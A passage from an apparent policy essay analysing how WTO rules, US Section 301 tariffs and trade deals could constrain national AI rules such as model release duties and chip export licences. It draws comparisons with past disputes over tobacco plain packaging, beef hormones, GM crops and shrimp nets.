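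The complaint's data processing heading is also the one that best fits a hosted AI model, though the complaint is not about AI. If the EU excluded Chinese AI models because of their origin, China could repeat almost every sentence of it.

The council cannot rule on the complaint, but the EU now knows which arguments China would use before a panel. At the same meeting, other members questioned cybersecurity measures in China and Vietnam, Indian measures on mobile apps and certain American measures on services. A government that complains about other countries' rules can therefore expect questions about its own.

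Committee questions work best when nobody disputes the draft's aim. When China objected in 2022 that no data set could be free of errors, the EU could soften the wording of the AI Act without weakening it much. But China objects to the main purpose of the Cybersecurity Act, and the EU cannot resolve that by adjusting the wording.

### Tariff threats

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair to American companies and impose tariffs on the country responsible, without a ruling from anyone else. Brazil's pending WTO complaint challenges two sets of these duties. The first, of 25 per cent, followed an investigation opened in July 2025 into several Brazilian policies, including rules on digital trade and electronic payments but also deforestation and tariffs on ethanol. The second, of 12.5 per cent, followed an investigation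 into forced labour. The duties therefore do not show what tariff the United States would impose on a country for its digital rules alone.

Imposing such tariffs without waiting for a WTO ruling is probably unlawful. In 2020 a panel ruled against US Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, rejecting the argument that they protected public morals. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear cases, so the ruling never became binding. Such appeals therefore protect the tariffs that Washington uses to press for changes abroad as well as the rules it adopts at home.

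The clearest examples of this pressure concern digital services taxes, which fall mostly on large American technology companies. After a Section 301 investigation of France's tax, the United States announced tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them before they took effect. France delayed collecting the tax in 2020, then resumed, and still has it.

Canada gave way completely. The United States had requested formal consultations under the USMCA in August 2024, but ten months later this had produced no result. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada gained little by this, because Trump broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

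American threats have since extended from taxes to regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, laws or regulations discriminated against American technology. In December the Office of the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States if the EU kept treating American firms unfairly. The list included Mistral, the French company that develops Europe's best-known AI models. Washington set no limit on the measures it threatened. A country that wins a WTO case can also choose its targets, but only after years of litigation and only up to the harm it has suffered.

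Few governments can apply this kind of pressure. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so a US tariff threat is credible and frightening. A tariff threat from Antigua would have no noticeable effect on the United States. China is the other obvious exception, since it can restrict exports of minerals that manufacturers everywhere need.

### Promises in exchange for lower tariffs

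In 2025 the United States also began writing its demands into trade deals. That October, Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade to limit American tariffs on its goods. It promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies, and to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests. It also promised to cooperate with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them.

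No panel decides whether Malaysia has kept these promises. The United States can raise its tariffs again if it thinks Malaysia has not, which makes the agreement much easier to enforce against Malaysia than against the United States. Despite the promise on export controls, Washington added Malaysia in November 2026 to the destinations for which exports of advanced chips need a licence.

Other partners made looser commitments. The EU said in a joint statement of August 2025 that it planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". South Korea agreed in November 2025 that its digital laws, including those on online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. No court would enforce these political statements, but a government that ignored one could expect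 a tariff threat.

The deals discourage digital services rules that burden American companies, which could include a strict release duty. They also encourage partners to adopt export licences for chips, which those governments might not have chosen themselves. In export policy, American trade pressure therefore helps spread regulation, although critics usually describe it as a threat to regulation.

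### Has pressure changed an AI rule?

A government that changes an AI rule after a foreign complaint may have done so for other reasons. The evidence that pressure led Canada to repeal its tax is a useful standard for judging such cases. The threat was public and named the tax, and the Canadian government linked the repeal to the trade talks. The reversal also came within two days of the threat, which would be hard to explain in any other way.

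No change to an AI rule meets that standard as clearly. The strongest example is the narrower access to source code in the EU's AI Act, because internal documents show that trade officials asked for changes. The softer wording on data sets is weaker evidence, because China was not alone in requesting it.

The most disputed case is the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. American pressure probably strengthened the case for a delay that many Europeans already wanted. The proposal followed months of American complaints about European digital rules, and some critics saw it as a concession to Washington. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a pause in July. The proposal also left in force the main duties on developers of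 general-purpose models, which matter most to the leading American laboratories. If American pressure had been the main cause, the Commission would probably have removed those duties first.

Better evidence would come from comparing dated drafts with dated threats, and from internal records like those that persuaded people in the source code case. The change should also match the foreign government's requests more closely than those of domestic companies. If countries that export a great deal to the United States dropped release duties in 2025 and 2026 while similar countries with less to lose kept them, trade pressure would be a good explanation. But so few countries regulate frontier models that this comparison could only be suggestive.

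Researchers can collect this evidence as events happen by following the EU's Cybersecurity Act, because China put its demands on record while the text was still a draft. If the final law omits "countries posing cybersecurity concerns", they should first check whether European telecoms companies, which would have to pay to replace Chinese equipment, also asked for that deletion.

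## Where comparisons with other policy fields hold and fail

People who expect outside bodies to constrain AI rules often argue by analogy. WTO panels have reviewed national rules on cigarettes, beef, genetically modified crops and fishing, and governments have sometimes changed the rules afterwards. By this analogy, panels could also review AI rules, since they too are national rules about something risky.

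The argument works only if AI rules resemble the others in the respects that made review possible and gave it some effect. Six conditions seem to matter:

1. A product crosses a border, so that a foreign government has some trade to complain about.
2. A panel can weigh the evidence about the danger and the rule.
3. Governments have agreed on a standard with which the panel can compare the rule.
4. The regulating government does not plead national security.
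5. The harm is slow enough for a ruling that takes years to be of use.
6. The regulating government is willing to lose, meaning that it will change the rule if the ruling goes against it.

The first and last of these conditions matter more than the third. There is usually no case without the first, and a ruling changes little if the last is not met. The third makes a panel's work easier, but panels have decided several of the best-known cases without it.

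### Plain cigarette packets

Since December 2012, Australian law has banned logos and brand colours on cigarette packets. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged the law at the WTO under the TBT Agreement and the agreement on intellectual property. They lost before a panel in June 2018, and two of them lost again on appeal in June 2020. (The Appellate Body had held its hearings before it became too small to take new appeals.)

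No country had tried plain packaging before Australia did, so the government could not show in advance that it reduced smoking and relied instead on a chain of evidence. Experiments had found that plain packets made cigarettes less appealing and health warnings more effective, and other research linked such attitudes to whether people start smoking or quit. The McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer's *The Australia – Plain Packaging disputes at the WTO* (2021) describes how the panel examined each link, using studies from before the law and data from roughly its first three years. The later data were hard to interpret because Australia had also raised tobacco taxes and enlarged the warnings. The panel asked whether the evidence came from qualified people and met the standards of their field, and said that its role was not to resolve scientific disputes.

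The Australian foreign ministry's *Executive Summary of Australia's Appellee Submission* (2018) counts nearly 30 expert reports on statistics, nearly 25 on public health and psychology, and 25 on other subjects in the dispute over Australia's tobacco plain packaging. The Appellate Body still found that the WTO panel had treated the complainants unfairly over two statistical problems, but the WTO's *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* records that the Appellate Body did not consider the errors serious enough to change the result.

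A government could defend a release duty with a similar chain, built from tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. But that chain would end with an attack that nobody has carried out, whereas Australia's ended with a disease that had killed people for decades.

The tobacco ruling on alternatives is also of only limited help to AI regulators. The complainants proposed four alternatives to plain packaging, including higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco. The panel had found that plain packaging restricted trade only by getting people to smoke less, which reduced imports. Any equally effective alternative would therefore reduce imports just as much, and the Appellate Body agreed that none of the four was less restrictive. A release duty restricts trade differently, because it delays safe models along with dangerous ones. A two-week test that caught as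 many dangerous models as a six-month test would restrict trade much less. A complainant challenging a release duty would therefore be more likely to find a less restrictive alternative than the tobacco complainants were.

Australia also defended its law without an agreed international standard. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty recommend plain packaging, but the panel held that they were not an international standard, partly because they left each country room to design its own version. Australia therefore did not get the TBT Agreement's presumption in its favour. But when the panel considered the trademark claims, it cited the guidelines as evidence that the law's purpose was important. International guidance on testing frontier models could help a government in the same way before any formal standard exists.

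Of the four test measures, only the release duty is much like plain packaging. The training licence usually fails the first condition. In a dispute over either of the two export licences, the complainant would want to buy rather than sell, and the government would defend the licence on security grounds, which Australia never needed to do for plain packaging.

### New Zealand waits for the result

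The WTO case against Australia's plain packaging law for tobacco also affected New Zealand, which nobody had sued. New Zealand's government decided in principle in April 2012 to copy the law. When ministers confirmed the decision in February 2013, they noted that they could delay enactment until the cases over Australia's law ended (New Zealand Cabinet, *Plain Packaging of Tobacco Products*, 2013). The minister in charge expected the WTO case to take another 12 to 18 months (Tobacco Reporter, *New Zealand set to follow Australia's lead on standardized packaging*, 2013), but the panel did not publish its report for another 64 months.

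New Zealand waited almost that long. Its parliament passed the law in September 2016, and it took effect in March 2018, three months before the report came out. ASPIRE Aotearoa (2018), a New Zealand tobacco research group, calculated that New Zealand took 53 months to make the law, compared with 18 in Australia, 20 in France, 22 in Ireland and 35 in the United Kingdom.

Official records make New Zealand's law on standardised tobacco packaging one of the best-documented cases of regulatory chill. The Cabinet Social Policy Committee's *Standardised Tobacco Product Packaging* (2015) refers to a December 2013 decision that the law's timing would have to take account of progress at the WTO. Officials do not seem to have expected to lose a trade challenge, since ASPIRE Aotearoa found that by 2014 they were already saying the bill complied with New Zealand's trade obligations.

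The WTO case seems to have contributed to New Zealand's delay, but it is hard to say how much, because the government had other reasons to hesitate. Britain and Ireland could have faced the same complaint, yet both had passed their plain packaging laws by November 2015. Kelsey (2018), in *Regulatory Chill*, describes a New Zealand government that was lukewarm about plain packaging from the start, and lists industry lobbying and a bias towards light regulation as further causes. The expected legal bills were modest. AJ Park's *New Zealand announces intention to introduce plain packaging* quotes Health Ministry estimates of at most US$6.7 million for a WTO case and an investment arbitration together. Fear of losing, and of harming New Zealand's reputation as a law-abiding trading country, probably mattered more than the fees.

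Other threats have done more to hold back regulation. Kelsey cites research that links tobacco companies' threats of an investment claim to Canada's decision in the 1990s to drop a plain packaging plan. *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, a review of studies on health policy, reports that similar threats later delayed a Canadian ban on calling cigarettes "light" or "mild".

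If China brought a case against the EU's release duty, governments planning to copy the AI Act might wait for the result, as New Zealand did. The delay could do more harm than it did with cigarettes, which were about as dangerous in 2016 as in 2012, because a country that put off a release duty for 53 months would leave several generations of increasingly capable models uncovered. Legal challenges are much less likely to delay American and Chinese export licences. Neither government has shown any sign of waiting for a panel, and the pending Chinese complaint has not stopped Washington from tightening its chip rules. A training licence might not be delayed either, because a country whose laboratories are mostly domestic would have little reason to expect a test case.

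### Hormones, modified crops and unknown risks

Food disputes look like a promising comparison because they concern scientific uncertainty. They fall under a separate WTO agreement, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). Article 5.1 requires governments to base measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally when there is too little scientific evidence for an assessment, but they must then seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

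In *EC – Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. International standards existed for five of the hormones, but governments had adopted them in 1995 by only 33 votes to 29. In 1998 the Appellate Body held that the EU could choose stricter protection than the standards provided. *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, presents the decision as favourable to the EU, but reports that the Appellate Body still ruled against the ban because the EU's risk assessment had not looked specifically at residues in the meat of treated cattle.

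The EU kept the ban, first losing exports to retaliatory duties and later opening its market to more American beef. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* recounts that in July 1999 the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. Canada retaliated on a smaller scale. The EU carried out more research and in 2003 adopted a revised ban, permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed a panel's findings against the revised ban but could not complete the analysis itself, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. Whether the revised ban is lawful therefore remains unsettled. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would admit more American beef from untreated cattle duty-free, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone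 Dispute* records that Washington announced an end to its extra duties in 2011.

*EC – Biotech* was mainly about delay. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The EU denied that it had a moratorium, but the panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* adds that the panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint.

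Several EU countries had also banned crops that the EU had already approved. They could not rely on Article 5.7 because the panel found that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, according to InforMEA. A government cannot show that the evidence is insufficient merely by disagreeing with an available assessment or finding it unsettling.

The EU accepted the ruling in principle but was slow to comply, agreeing six extensions of the deadline with Canada alone. By December 2010 it had authorised 34 genetically modified products since the panel began, although the United States complained that approvals had stopped again that August, according to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010). The ruling helped the complainants to ask for decisions, but it did not require the EU to give up its approval system.

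The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so none of these duties applies directly to an AI rule. It deals with pests, diseases, and substances such as additives and toxins in food, drink and animal feed. A complainant might argue that it covers a model-release duty meant to stop models from helping someone spread a crop disease. The agreement does cover measures that protect plants from disease-causing organisms, and the *Biotech* panel read its definitions broadly. But the argument would stretch the agreement considerably, because the duty regulates software and the organism would appear only if a criminal made and released it.

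Governments regulating AI are therefore free of a requirement that the EU twice failed to meet, but they also cannot rely on Article 5.7, which addresses their main difficulty. The article would be a sensible model for regulating a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure. A government following it would act now, fund research and review the rule on a fixed date. A ministry could voluntarily put those steps into an AI law. They would not create a legal presumption in its favour, but they would help to show that the rule responded to danger and that the government was willing to relax it.

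The lesson about delay applies to AI better than the lesson about science. If a government requires approval to supply a service it has promised to open, GATS requires it to decide on complete applications within a reasonable period. The TBT Agreement requires product checks to be completed as quickly as possible. Suppose a regulator never rejects a foreign model but takes eight months to review each one, while developers replace their models every six months. Each foreign model would be obsolete before customers could buy it. A complainant could challenge the delay without disputing that the models are dangerous, much as the crop exporters did.

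That argument applies to a release duty, and perhaps to a training licence for a foreign-owned laboratory that sells access to its models. It does not apply to the model access licence, because GATS gives foreign customers little protection. Delays in granting chip licences can be challenged under GATT instead, and the 1988 semiconductor ruling is a closer precedent for that than the modified maize case.

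### Shrimp nets and training runs

In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body considered whether a government can refuse a product because of how foreigners made it. The dispute concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles. American law required shrimp boats to fit their nets with a turtle excluder device, a grid and trapdoor that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that the rule had nothing to do with the shrimp, which are the same whether or not a turtle drowned in the net.

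In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a US law restricting shrimp imports from countries that did not require turtle escape devices in nets could fall under the general exceptions to trade rules. It noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, and left open whether a government could protect animals with no such connection to its territory. The United States still lost, partly because it had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt but the complainants about four months, and because it had refused shrimp caught with the device if the boat came from an uncertified country. It won a second case after changing how it applied the law.

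Suppose Norway bans the sale of any model whose developer did not protect the weights from theft during training. Theft abroad could endanger Norwegians, because thieves can use stolen weights from anywhere. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop cybercriminals or disloyal employees. If Norway had demanded that level immediately, it would have shut out every developer. The ban would be easier to defend under *US – Shrimp* if Norway gave all countries the same time to adapt, accepted other equally effective protections, and judged each developer on its own security instead of its government's laws.

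Norway would still have a weaker defence than the United States had. GATS lacks the exception for natural resources that the Americans used, so Norway would have to show that its ban was necessary to protect life or health. But Norway's market is small, which gives foreign developers little reason to change, and the weights it kept out could still be stolen abroad.

Evidence would be harder to obtain too. An inspector can look at a fishing net, but a regulator cannot tell from a model's answers how secure a data centre in Texas was. Norway would depend on records or foreign auditors. The ozone treaty's members gave up a similar import ban for much the same reason.

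If a training condition does change the finished model, Norway could defend it more easily. For example, Norway could require developers to remove instructions for making pathogens from the training data, and then test whether the model still helps users make them. The rule would concern the product as well as the process, so Norway could defend it partly with its own evaluators' findings.

None of this makes the ordinary training licence more vulnerable. It resembles the American rule requiring American boats to use excluder devices, which the four complainants did not object to. The comparison matters when a government extends its training rules to models made abroad, because the rules then become a condition of release. For the export licences, it matters only if a government withholds chips or models to make another country regulate AI, as would happen under some of the proposed treaties.

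### Arms control without judges

People who want an international body to supervise AI usually cite nuclear inspections as a comparison. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records and install seals and cameras. If the agency's board finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without going through a court, as it did with Iran in 2006.

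This kind of body enforces restrictions that states have accepted, whereas a WTO panel hears complaints that a state has restricted too much. The precedent therefore supports the claim that states could create an AI inspectorate, but not the claim that an existing body could strike down a national AI rule.

Belfield finds the comparison with nuclear supply attractive because the AI supply chain is even more concentrated. Goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. That is a good reason to think suppliers could control chips, but a weaker reason to think they could control models. Uranium must be mined and can be weighed by an inspector, whereas anyone with access to model weights can copy them at almost no cost. The original stays where it was, so counting what remains in a laboratory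 would not reveal a theft.

Belfield also compares prior approval for large training runs with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The comparison is a good one because all three are permits for a domestic activity that could hurt people abroad. But governments normally issue such permits themselves, with no foreign panel to review a refusal, so the comparison gives little reason to expect outside review of training licences.

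The export-control groups are the closest comparison for the two export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including electronics. Members agree on lists of sensitive items by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The groups do not rule on disputes, so a buyer whose application fails cannot appeal to them.

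Export control regimes influence their members, mostly toward stricter controls. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, a government is supposed to consult a member that has refused a sale before making the same sale itself. A government can also cite a regime's list to object to another country's stricter controls, but the list doesn't oblige that country to loosen them. China has complained that the American list is longer than the international ones, but the United States has kept it.

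Jaffe notes that governments have very rarely challenged one another's security export controls under trade law, although such controls are common. He suspects that they have deliberately left the law vague. The rarity of challenges is poor evidence that the controls are lawful, since a government may hold back to protect its own controls. It is much better evidence about the sixth condition, because for decades states that could have asked a panel to judge export controls have preferred not to risk a ruling.

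### The fields side by side

The table compares the four fields with the four test measures. "Partly" means that the condition held for some claims or products and failed for others.

| | Product crosses a border | Evidence a panel can weigh | Agreed standard | Free of security claims | Harm slow enough | Willing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco packaging | Yes | Yes | Guidelines only | Yes | Yes | Untested, as Australia won |
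| Hormones and modified crops | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Shrimp and turtles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arms and dual-use goods | Yes | Rarely, as much is secret | Yes, within each group | No | Varies | No |
| Training licence | Rarely | Partly | No | Sometimes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Chip export licence | Yes | Partly, as much is secret | No | No | Partly | No |
| Model access licence | Weights as goods, hosted use as a service | Partly, as much is secret | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
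| Release duty | Yes | Yes for ordinary faults, partly for catastrophes | Not yet | Usually | Yes for ordinary faults | Depends on the government |

Counting the entries would be misleading because one failure can outweigh five successes. The chip export licence meets the first condition more clearly than any other AI measure, but the security claim and American resistance to adverse rulings matter more than that. The lack of a standard is less damaging to the release duty, since Australia and the United States both won cases without one.

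### When AI is an ordinary product

AI resembles some of what trade panels have already seen, and some of the arguments for treating it as a special case apply to digital trade generally. *Are Digital Trade Disputes “Trade Disputes”?* (2021) argues that WTO procedures may not suit disputes under a new agreement on electronic commerce, for two reasons. The disputes would involve consumers and companies as well as governments, and the agreement might oblige governments to protect values such as privacy, whereas older agreements only permit them to. The chapter therefore proposes special procedures that would let private parties take part.

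These are reasonable proposals for a new agreement, but they do not show that existing panels would be unable to cope. Conventional disputes also affect people who cannot take part in them. Smokers, tobacco farmers and doctors all had an interest in the packaging case, in which 41 governments took part. The chapter itself accepts that panels can handle some digital disputes under existing rules, citing *US – Gambling*.

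Many of the requirements in a release duty are familiar from rules on cars, medicines and machinery. The developer must describe the product, test it, report accidents and correct faults. Suppose a country requires developers to test assistants that advise nurses on drug doses, and one assistant gives 40 dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions before correction and 10 afterwards. Without a theory of superintelligence, a panel could understand those figures, ask whether a cheaper test would have found the same errors, and check whether the ministry applied the rule equally to a domestically developed assistant.

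Other regulated products also keep changing. Flu vaccines change almost every year as the virus does, and regulators use a shortened procedure for the new version instead of starting again. A regulator could treat small updates to an AI model similarly, requiring a full evaluation only when the developer trains a new model or the model's abilities rise sharply. If the regulator required a full evaluation after every update, a complainant could cite the vaccine procedure as evidence that a less restrictive approach was feasible.

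One law may contain different kinds of duties. One article might require clear instructions for users, and another might require developers to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. A complainant can challenge only the first, and a panel can rule on each separately. A government that justifies the whole law by the risk of catastrophe may therefore have evidence that doesn't support the instructions requirement. To defend that requirement, it would need the sort of evidence that regulators of medicines or machinery already collect, such as how often users misunderstand instructions and what happens when they do.
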